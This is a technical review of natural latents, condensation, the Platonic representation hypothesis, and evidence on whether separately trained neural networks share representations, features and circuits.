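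The same half-bit appears for a biased coin or die. A second run as long as the first halves the variance of the estimated bias, which amounts to ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, however long the runs are. The error in the coin example was only 0.058 bits because that figure was for the majority side, which discards the fine detail that one batch leaves uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell list a die's bias among their approximate natural latents, which is fair if the error is measured relative to the information the runs share. For a coin, two runs of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits and two runs of a million share about 8.9, so the half-bit matters less as the runs get longer, though it stays the same size.

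Small uncertainties can even be essential. The total number of heads in both batches is a very good estimate of the unknown bias, but it can't replace the bias. Someone who knows the total can subtract the heads in the first batch to get the exact number in the second, so the total creates a tight connection between the batches when it should remove one. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, gives the equivalent example with a die and traces the subtlest mistakes in using the theory to this point.

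### From stochastic to deterministic latents

A comment on one of the later posts gives an everyday example of a stochastic latent. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. If the temperature explains the whole connection between these two signs, and either sign reveals about as much about the temperature as both do, then the temperature is roughly a stochastic natural latent, even though the mirror doesn't show the exact temperature. Either sign also nearly determines a cruder variable, whether the room is in the range at which mirrors fog.

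Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is a good stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This matters because stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, while deterministic ones give the cleaner guarantee of translation. They offered $500 for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof was meant to show that if the stochastic latent has errors of ε, the deterministic one has errors of at most about 9ε, but one step turned out to be invalid and they could not repair it. The translation theorem still held, because it assumes deterministic redundancy from the start, but for a year nobody knew how much that assumption limited its generality.

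*Redux* gave a new proof in August 2026, which bounds the sum of the deterministic latent's errors. A comment on the post explains why no such bound can hold for the redundancy errors alone if the deterministic latent must also explain at least as much of the connection as the original does. In the earlier example of two bits that agree 90% of the time, suppose the original latent shows X₁ with a probability of one in a thousand and is otherwise blank. It explains a thousandth of the connection, with a redundancy error of less than 0.0005 bits. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random. It must either be constant and explain nothing, which is very slightly worse than the original, or have a redundancy error of about 0.47 bits, which is a thousand times the original's. A bound on the sum avoids this problem because the constant latent's total error is almost the same as the original's.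 Separate bounds might also be possible if the deterministic latent may explain slightly less than the original, by some fixed amount or proportion, since the example doesn't rule them out.

### Agents who predict differently

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but Alice and Bob must make exactly the same predictions about the two observables. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows how much this requirement matters.

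Their example is a channel that carries a million random bits. If the channel works, the output X₂ equals the input X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a million random bits unrelated to X₁. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and gives the broken case a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Bob gives that same probability to the working case.

For Alice, the whole message is an excellent natural latent, with an error of less than a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the constant latent is equally good, since he expects nothing to connect input and output. One latent contains a million bits about the channel and the other contains none. Yet the distance between their predictions is only about 50 bits by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

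D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is the average amount of evidence for P over Q that an observation provides when P is right. Fifty bits are a great deal of evidence in everyday terms, but a longer message would make the gap between the latents as large as we like without increasing them. No theorem can therefore bound the difference between two natural latents by the divergence between the predictions alone.

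Readers of the post questioned whether this was a fault. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so perhaps a few bits of evidence should be able to overturn a set of concepts. Another suggestion was that a sensible agent would keep one set of concepts for a working channel and another for a broken one, and assign a probability to each, rather than look for one latent to cover both cases. Alice and Bob would then have the same concepts and disagree only about how likely each case is. People seem to handle rival hypotheses this way, but the theorem does not require agents to do so.

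Wentworth and Lorell found partial fixes. If each agent builds its latent by resampling the observables from one another, the two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the channel. In July 2024 they extended this to a general bound, which is weak because it grows with the number of variables. The following month, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* showed that if a latent is natural over a weighted mixture of models and stays natural when the weights change, it is also natural over every model in the mixture. Agents that weight the models differently could safely use such a latent, if one exists.

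People and AI systems are unlikely to agree exactly about anything complicated, so this gap limits what the theorem can guarantee about them. A commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out a second limit, which is that perfect agreement about observables helps only with concepts that the observables nearly determine, and people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine, such as whether a friend is sincere.

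### How to divide up the world

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and the division can determine whether a natural latent exists. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrated this with two particles on a line, either both left of its midpoint or both right of it. If both are near −10 or both near +10, each with an independent bell-curve error of width 1, the side is a natural latent to an excellent approximation, because either position reveals it and the positions are independent once the side is known.

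A physicist might describe the same particles by their centre of mass, (X₁ + X₂)/2, and their separation, X₁ − X₂. This loses no information, since the positions can be recovered from these two numbers. But the separation depends only on the errors, so it contains no information about the side. With errors of this kind, the two new variables are completely independent, so the only natural latent between them is an empty one, even though the centre of mass still contains information about the side.

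Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because causes act locally and an evolving creature's senses don't deliver data that mix distant patches of space. Changing the description within a patch doesn't affect the theory. Jenner was tentatively sceptical, because the centre of mass is a reasonable description and many small local changes of variables can add up to a change that involves a whole system. For objects spread out in space, the positions of their parts seem the more natural starting point, but it is less obvious what the parts would be for concepts such as debt or friendship.

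Even a good division can be too fine. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. Requiring only that the latent can be recovered from all the atoms but one is too weak, because we can recognise a dog from far fewer. Wentworth has suggested requiring that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to recover the latent. The simplest version of this fails, because a message can be encoded so that any 2% of the variables are enough to recover it, but any smaller set gives no information about it. He described the question as an active research topic.

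### Translations that nobody can compute

Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's even if nobody can calculate it in practice. Cryptographers use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose Bob's latent is g(X₁), where g is a one-way function that gives a different output for every input. Bob's latent then contains the same information as X₁, so it mediates, and the theorem applies. Alice's temperature is a function of Bob's latent, but calculating the temperature from that latent might take longer than the age of the universe.

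Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this objection to all of Wentworth's information-theoretic results, and he agreed with it. When people say that minds share concepts, they usually mean that translating between them would be fairly easy. There is a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation, and perhaps most of the results would carry over to it, but nobody has shown that they do. One-way functions may be rare in practice because a trained network has little reason to scramble its own variables, but this is a claim about training, which is not part of the theorem.

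### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation" addresses the same question with many latents at once. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), contrasts it with Claude Shannon's classical problem of encoding a message as briefly as possible when the receiver needs all of it. A well-compressed file is short, but finding a single fact in it usually means unpacking the whole file. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts information into separate pieces, so a typical question needs only a few of them. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, calls this advantage local relevance.

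Three photographs show how it works. The first two are of one dog and the third is of another. Suppose that there is one bit of information about dogs in general, a, which all three reveal, and one bit about the first dog, b, which only its own two photographs reveal. Each photograph also has one bit of detail of its own: p, q and r. Then

X₁ = (a, b, p), X₂ = (a, b, q), X₃ = (a, r).

The three photographs together have no natural latent. The bit a is redundant but doesn't explain b. Together, a and b mediate, but they can't both be recovered from the third photograph.

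Condensation allows one latent for each group of observables and labels it with the group to which it contributes. Here a belongs to the group {1, 2, 3}, b to {1, 2}, and each private detail to its own photograph. The latents for the remaining groups are empty. Eisenstat requires that the latents contributing to an observable should determine it exactly. He then gives the model a score for every set of observables S, by adding up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to anything in S:

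score(S) = Σ H(Λ_G | latents for larger groups containing G),

where the sum runs over every group G that overlaps S. The score can't be lower than H(X_S), the entropy of the observables in S, and a perfect condensation reaches that minimum for every S at once.

The model of the photographs does so. Its score for the third photograph alone is 2 bits, from a and r, which equals that photograph's entropy. A model that put a and b together in the top latent would score 3 bits for that photograph, because any query about it would also have to retrieve b, a fact about the wrong dog.

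*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) sets out Eisenstat's main results. A perfect condensation exists if and only if any one observable in a group is enough to determine the group's latent, and the latents depend on one another only through those for larger groups. If two agents, Alice and Bob, have perfect condensations of the same observables, then Alice's latents for any group and for all larger groups containing it, taken together, are a function of Bob's corresponding latents, and vice versa.

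The agreement covers bundles of latents because individual latents can differ. For example, Bob could replace b with a variable that equals 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. His scores would be just as good, and a and the new variable together would still determine b, but he would have no separate concept for the fact about the first dog.

Another theorem covers imperfect condensations, where some information about a concept may be stored in neighbouring ones. It bounds how uncertain Alice's latent remains once a somewhat larger bundle of Bob's latents is known. The summary applies the scores to 36 points in a plane that fall into four clusters, in two groups of two. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on one set of points and very badly on most others. A model with latents for the groups, the clusters and their common shape does much better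 on most sets. Its scores aren't perfect, because a single point doesn't locate the centre of its cluster exactly.

Condensation generalises natural latents. The summary proves that any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error, in which the latent sits at the top and each observable keeps its own details. Conversely, for every subset of the observables, any approximate condensation yields a natural latent of the weaker kind, which can be recovered from all the observables but one. It yields the stronger kind when the observables in the subset share nothing at lower levels. The agreement theorem for natural latents then follows as a special case.

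The extra structure suits concepts that form hierarchies, as "dog" and "mammal" do, but the earlier difficulties remain. The agents must still start from the same list of observables, and the functions that connect their bundles may still be infeasible to compute. Both agents must also have organised their knowledge so that the scores are low for every set of observables at once, and the theory does not show that training a network would produce this organisation.

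## Do separately trained networks represent the same data alike?

None of these theorems shows that training makes networks alike, so the convergence claim needs evidence from real networks. Researchers usually test it by giving separately trained networks the same data and comparing their activity. The results so far support the limited claim that networks represent broadly the same things as similar, especially if they take in the same kind of data. The scores used to support stronger claims are easy to misread.

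Researchers compare two networks by checking whether inputs that are similar to each other in one are also similar in the other. If both networks represent a wolf as similar to a dog and unlike a bus, their representations are alike in that respect, however many numbers each uses. Researchers can't compare the activity number by number, because one network may turn an image into 768 numbers and another into 4,096. Even when two networks have the same design, nothing makes the seventeenth neuron represent the same thing in both.

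### Two ways to score agreement

Suppose network A turns each of six pictures into one number, while network B turns each into two:

| Picture | Network A | Nearest in A | Network B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | Dog | (0, 0) | Dog |
| Dog | 1 | Wolf | (2, 0) | Cat |
| Cat | 3 | Dog | (2, 1) | Dog |
| Car | 10 | Bus | (8, 5) | Bus |
| Bus | 12 | Car | (8, 8) | Lorry |
| Lorry | 15 | Bus | (9, 8) | Bus |

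The nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where n is the number of inputs and N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in network A. With k = 1, the networks agree about the wolf, the cat, the car and the lorry, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. If somebody shuffled the labels on network B's points, each picture's neighbour would match with a probability of one in five. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1).

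Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the subject of *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), uses the amounts of similarity as well. For each network, subtract the average activity from the activity for every input. Then, for every pair of inputs i and j, multiply the two lists together number by number and add up the products. This gives a table of similarities, K_A(i, j) for network A and K_B(i, j) for network B, and the score compares the tables:

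CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) · K_B(i, j) / √[Σ K_A(i, j)² · Σ K_B(i, j)²].

CKA is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Rotating a network's activity, or multiplying all of it by the same number, doesn't change the score.

For the six pictures, CKA is 0.98, compared with an average of about 0.2 after shuffling. It is high because the gap between animals and vehicles accounts for most of the variation in both tables and is similar in both. Whether the dog is closer to the wolf or to the cat hardly affects CKA, but it determines a sixth of the neighbour overlap score.

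### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different data, designs and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are images and sentences, and the real things are the events that produce them. The hypothesis is narrower than Wentworth's convergence claim because it covers only networks, but more ambitious because it concerns the geometry of a whole representation and not just which concepts a network has.

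Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with each other and found that models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. They also compared vision models with language models that had learned only from text. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, then measured what share of these matched the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model. The average share rose roughly linearly with the quality of the language model. It reached 0.16, which is sixteen times the chance level of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

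"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers three explanations for the trend. First, fewer representations are suitable for a network that must do many tasks. Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to learn the best representation, if there is one. Third, training favours simple solutions, which should stop a huge network from learning a needlessly complicated representation of its own.

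They also proved convergence in an idealised case. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occurred close together in time from observations that did not. At the optimum, and apart from a constant, the similarity that such a network assigns to observations a and b is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and that no two events share either. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences, so an image network and a text network arrive at the same table of similarities. Real captions break this assumption. They leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech", a counterexample that came from a reviewer of the paper.

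*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) has a similar theorem for networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view from that of another. Two such networks learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of that world. The choice of pairs matters because a network trained on corrupted copies of a single observation learns a representation specific to its kind of data, rather than the representation of the world it would learn from two observations of the same scene.

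### Calibrating the scores against shuffled data

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike, and traced this to the networks' width and depth.

Some of a wide network's many features will match another network's by accident when there are few inputs. If two networks each produced d independent random features for n inputs, their CKA would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 features and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5, even though the networks would have nothing in common. The features of real networks are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width.

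Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

The proposed remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. Let τ be the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is then

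max[0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ)].

Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores of 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as before. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but left the correlation for neighbour overlap near 0.85. Other global measures behaved like CKA, and video models showed the same pattern. The networks' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on one overall geometry.

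### What the surviving agreement consists of

Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car might be a lorry because there is no other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more candidates. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 candidates, and 0.8% out of 15 million. The lower figure is still about 12,000 times chance, but identical representations would agree however many candidates there were, and most of the remaining matches were near-duplicate pictures. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

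The difference comes from the details each kind of model uses to separate similar items. For a photograph of a car, the closest match in a vision model may be another car in the same pose, while the closest match in a language model may be a caption about the same make of car in any pose. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the number of candidates, the overlap stayed stable as that number grew. They concluded that image and text models share a coarse arrangement of categories. Longer captions increased the agreement, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words.

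They also tested 55 language models and found that recent models no longer followed the upward trend of 2024 on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The captions may partly explain this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that networks are alike in which attributes they record for each object. In their mathematical model, every object has a short list of attributes that is the same for all networks, but each network encodes the attributes in its own directions and with its own strengths. Two objects with many attributes in common will be close together in any good network, so objects have the same neighbours across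 networks. The distances between objects still differ from one network to another because the encoding strengths differ.

Some evidence supports this account. When Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the networks' activity into features, the resulting lists of features often agreed more closely across networks than the original activity did. Networks also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as we would expect if some of the disagreement comes from learning poorly from few examples. This explanation is the most favourable to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a common list of attributes is close to a common pool of concepts. It doesn't establish that individual features match from one network to the next, which is a separate line of research.

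*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Aristotelian hypothesis rests on an uneven comparison. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them, so either difference could explain why only neighbour overlap kept its upward trend after calibration. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two networks share. This measure also kept its upward trend after calibration. When the lengths of the shared links had to match as well, the trend flattened at both the local and the global scale. By this account, networks converge on which inputs are related, at both scales, but much less on exact distances.

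### Did the calibration remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reviewed the dispute in October in *From Plato to Aristotle* and argued that much of it came from using measures of different strictness. For example, finding the ten nearest neighbours among millions of pictures is a finer test than finding them among 1,024, so a fall in the score is at least partly due to the larger set. They also found that the tree measure is mostly neighbour overlap in another form. A minimum spanning tree always links an input to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared were of this kind.

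Their most important objection concerns the calibration of CKA. The best real score and the best shuffled score may come from different layers. Imagine that a small model's best pair of layers scores 0.50 and a larger model's scores 0.55, and that the threshold for those layers is 0.10 in both cases. If the larger model has another layer that gets high scores by chance, its overall threshold might be 0.30. The calibrated scores are then

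(0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.44 for the small model, and
(0.55 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.36 for the large one.

An upward trend has become a downward one, although the layers that produced the real scores had the same threshold.

Calibration had a similar effect on real models. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and in the BLOOMZ family from 0.89 to −0.02. In the Pythia family, where the raw scores grew faster than the thresholds, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested.

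This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it in favour of the original hypothesis. Two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Calibrating every pair of layers separately before choosing the best also reversed the LLaMA-1 result, which the researchers had not expected. A mismatch between layers therefore can't be the whole explanation. Scaling the activity differently beforehand changed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00. Trends that depend so heavily on such choices are weak evidence in either direction.

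### Untrained networks agree too

Shuffling the data shows how much agreement to expect by chance, but not how much comes from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they also tested untrained versions with random weights. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

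All these models are transformers, so they pass information between words in a similar way. Even with random weights, a transformer will probably respond similarly to texts that look similar, so two of them can agree without having learned anything. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them less alike as each develops its own methods.

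The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs care, because trained and untrained networks may agree about different things. Two untrained networks might both treat two questions as similar because they are long, while two trained networks might do so because the questions are both about photosynthesis. Training could then replace the first kind of agreement with the second, even as the total score fell. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found some evidence for this. Untrained vision models shared features among themselves about as much as trained ones did (0.223 for untrained and 0.196 for trained, on the paper's scale), but they were much worse at predicting activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, with an average correlation of 0.162, compared with 0.355 for trained models.

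The baseline similarity between untrained networks also varies widely. In *The Platonic Defense* (2026), trained image encoders agreed 30 to 100 times more than untrained ones. A raw similarity score therefore means little without a score from untrained versions of the same networks on the same data.

Similarity among the trained language models depended on the layer. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models encoded the questions in similar ways but differed in how they produced answers. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics. If networks resembled one another because they had all captured reality, they would probably be more alike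 on the problems they got right.

Architecture also mattered in another experiment. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in simulated environments. The predictors all had the same design, but each received its input from a different vision model. Predictors that used transformer-based vision models mostly grew more alike during training. The one that used a ResNet, an older kind of vision network, stayed different from the rest despite the shared environment, and it was also worse at most of the tasks.

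### Translating between networks without a dictionary

Some of the best evidence for shared geometry comes from translating between text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both. For one pair of models, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the converted one 99% of the time. Its average rank was 1.19, compared with 4,169 for a naive baseline, which is about what guessing would achieve.

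This is possible only if the two sets of embeddings have nearly the same shape. Similarly, a person can match two unlabelled maps of a city, drawn at different angles, only because both show the same pattern of streets.

Later methods are simpler and more reliable. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses only linear transformations, and *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports that this method and a newer one match embeddings nearly perfectly for every pair of text models tested. The original vec2vec was unstable. For one pair, it ranked the right embedding about 4,186th on average, while the two newer methods ranked it first or very near first. If a linear map is enough, text models' embeddings must differ by little more than a change of coordinates.

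Translation between images and text is less precise. Without matched pairs, the newer method could recover the general kind of object and scene a caption described, but it needed matched pairs to recover the details. This is consistent with the finding that image and text models share coarse categories but differ in finer distinctions.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests what representations do as well as their geometry. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a network's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word, and they did the same for an image classifier's categories. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately matched the directions for other words between language and vision models. They then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one part of an image inside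 a model that handles both images and text. That model reported a different object in that part of the image and nowhere else. This shows that one network can use a direction taken from another, which a similarity score can't show. But because the model receiving the direction had also learned from text, the result is weaker evidence about networks that learn only from images.

### From similar geometry to shared concepts

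Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that two networks divide the world into the same concepts. Suppose that one network has a neuron for a gear's speed ω and another for its temperature T, measured in suitable units, while a second network's two neurons record

(ω + T)/√2 and (T − ω)/√2.

The second pair of numbers is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees. Rotation preserves all the distances, so neighbour overlap and CKA both equal 1, even though neither neuron in the second network records speed alone. These scores therefore can't test the claim that minds share the concepts of speed and temperature but not hybrids of the two.

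A probe could still find a direction for speed in the second network's activity, so whether that network "has" speed depends on what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that claims about representations are incomplete until researchers state which transformations change only the description. The two networks have the same representation if rotations count as such changes, but not if each neuron's role matters. The theorem about natural latents is more permissive than either standard, because it allows any reversible change of variables.

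A low CKA score can also be misleading. Two networks might each have a direction that accurately encodes speed but accounts for only 1% of the variation in their activity. If the other 99% differed, their CKA could be close to zero, even though researchers could find speed in both.

Philosophers also object that similarity scores don't show what a representation refers to. A network might produce the same pattern of activity for dogs and for wolves at dusk. The pattern could mean "dog", with occasional mistakes, or it could mean "dog or wolf at dusk". Another network trained on similar photographs might respond the same way, so a high similarity score wouldn't show which meaning is correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this general objection to similarity measures and recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks. *The Representational Alignment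 Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks share structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation, partly because reality is not a representation and so can't be what representations converge to.

A network's activity can contain information that the network hardly uses. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be right, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. But when they removed the relevant part of the activity, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed, depending on the method, so the models hardly relied on the information they shared.

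## Do separately trained networks contain the same features and circuits?

Two networks can group the same inputs together but process them with different internal components. For example, rotating one network's activity changes every neuron's activation but not the CKA score, which measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. These differences matter when researchers want to apply findings from one network to another. By late 2026, the evidence was that separately trained networks share many features and often solve a task by the same general method, but can differ in the circuits that carry it out. Some of the apparent differences come from the tools researchers use to find features.

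### Weak and strong universality

*Convergent Learning*, published by Yixuan Li and colleagues in 2016, matched individual neurons between networks. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the general hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form in different networks. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), Olah's team found that the early layers of many image networks contain detectors for curves and for places where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one. The circuits behind these detectors were also analogous across networks.

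Chughtai, Chan and Nanda divide the hypothesis into two claims. Strong universality means all networks trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits. Weak universality means they follow the same underlying principles, but each network implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that recurring features and circuits support the weak claim. It considers the strong claim less well supported because the usual evidence, whole-network similarity scores, has proved fragile.

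The natural abstraction hypothesis requires separately trained networks to share features, but not circuits. One network might work out a gear's speed from the blur in a picture and another from two successive positions, and both would represent speed. A difference in circuits therefore counts against the hypothesis only if the features differ too.

### How researchers match features

The simplest way to compare two networks is to run the same text through both and correlate their neurons' activity. If the activity of two neurons, one from each network, rises and falls together over a million words, they probably respond to the same thing. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) credits a study of GPT-2 with finding the first such "universal" neurons in language models. It also describes later work that correlated sparse-autoencoder features and found statistically significant agreement at almost every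 layer after the input. Agreement can be statistically significant and still weak, because it only has to exceed what chance would produce.

Researchers now often prefer autoencoder features to neurons because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Each feature has a direction, which is the pattern it adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the network's activity. If two autoencoders were trained on the same network, researchers can compare their features by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The standard Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total similarity. Directions in different networks have no common coordinates, so comparing those networks requires either correlations or a way to translate between their coordinates.

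A third option is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features for several networks at once. Each feature has a separate direction for each network, and it belongs to only one network if its directions in the others have zero length. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders hardly ever produce such features, because training pushes every feature to help reconstruct the activations of all the networks. The paper's alternative reserves some features for each network in advance.

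A study's design can affect how much sharing researchers find. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many sub-networks. The researchers counted 18,940 shared features and 910 found only in the mixture-of-experts model. But they had designated some features as shared beforehand, so the ratio partly reflects their settings.

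### Shared features in language models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed positive evidence. It trained one dictionary on four language models of about a billion parameters each. The models came from different families (Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma) and split text into words and word-parts differently, so the researchers first matched up their activity on the same stretches of text. On average, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activity, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders.

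When each model's activity alone determined which 128 features were active at a given point in the text, an average of 59 were the same in all four models. The strengths of the shared features were also 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of features trained separately and paired afterwards.

Some of this agreement comes from the training itself, which rewards the models' encoders for using the same features. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and attached new models to it. One was Qwen3.5-2B, in which three quarters of the layers use a different attention mechanism. The frozen features explained 97% as much of the model's activity as an autoencoder trained for it alone. The model's encoder still had to learn which features to activate, but the result shows that features learned from other networks can describe the model's activity almost as compactly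 as features learned from the model itself.

The features' functions were less consistent across models. Ognev and colleagues scored each labelled feature on how well it captures a pattern in the input and on its effect on the output. Across pairs of models, these scores correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48. Many of the easiest features to find were tied to particular words. The researchers searched for features from 13 families of higher-level concept and accepted only those that responded correctly in all four models. Most candidates failed, but one that passed responded to the same evaluative concept in two languages.

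*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) found a similar level of agreement with a different method. It translated the activity of four models into a common space and then trained a single autoencoder there, with 32 features active at a time. On matched inputs, any two models shared about 24 of the 32 active features. The figure was the same for pairs that included a fifth model that was not used to train the autoencoder.

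A stricter test is to copy a feature's value from one network to another and see whether the second network's behaviour changes to match. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, did this with small networks that count items. The method finds the part of each network's activity that holds the running count, copies the value across, and checks whether the receiving network continues from the new number. It worked between networks with different seeds (the random numbers that set their starting weights) and between different architectures. This is direct evidence that the networks use the same variable, though almost any way of doing this task would require a count.

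### When two autoencoders disagree about one network

Much of the best-known evidence against shared features comes from studies of a single network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network activity in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if it matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in both the part that detects features and the part that rebuilds the activity. Two autoencoders for the language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight, and some of these had clear meanings.

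This result limits what autoencoders can show about whether two networks have the same features. If two autoencoders trained on the same network share only 30% of their features, two networks whose autoencoders match at 30% could be identical. The result isn't evidence that networks differ, because each comparison involved only one network.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated the cause by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features were more often about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

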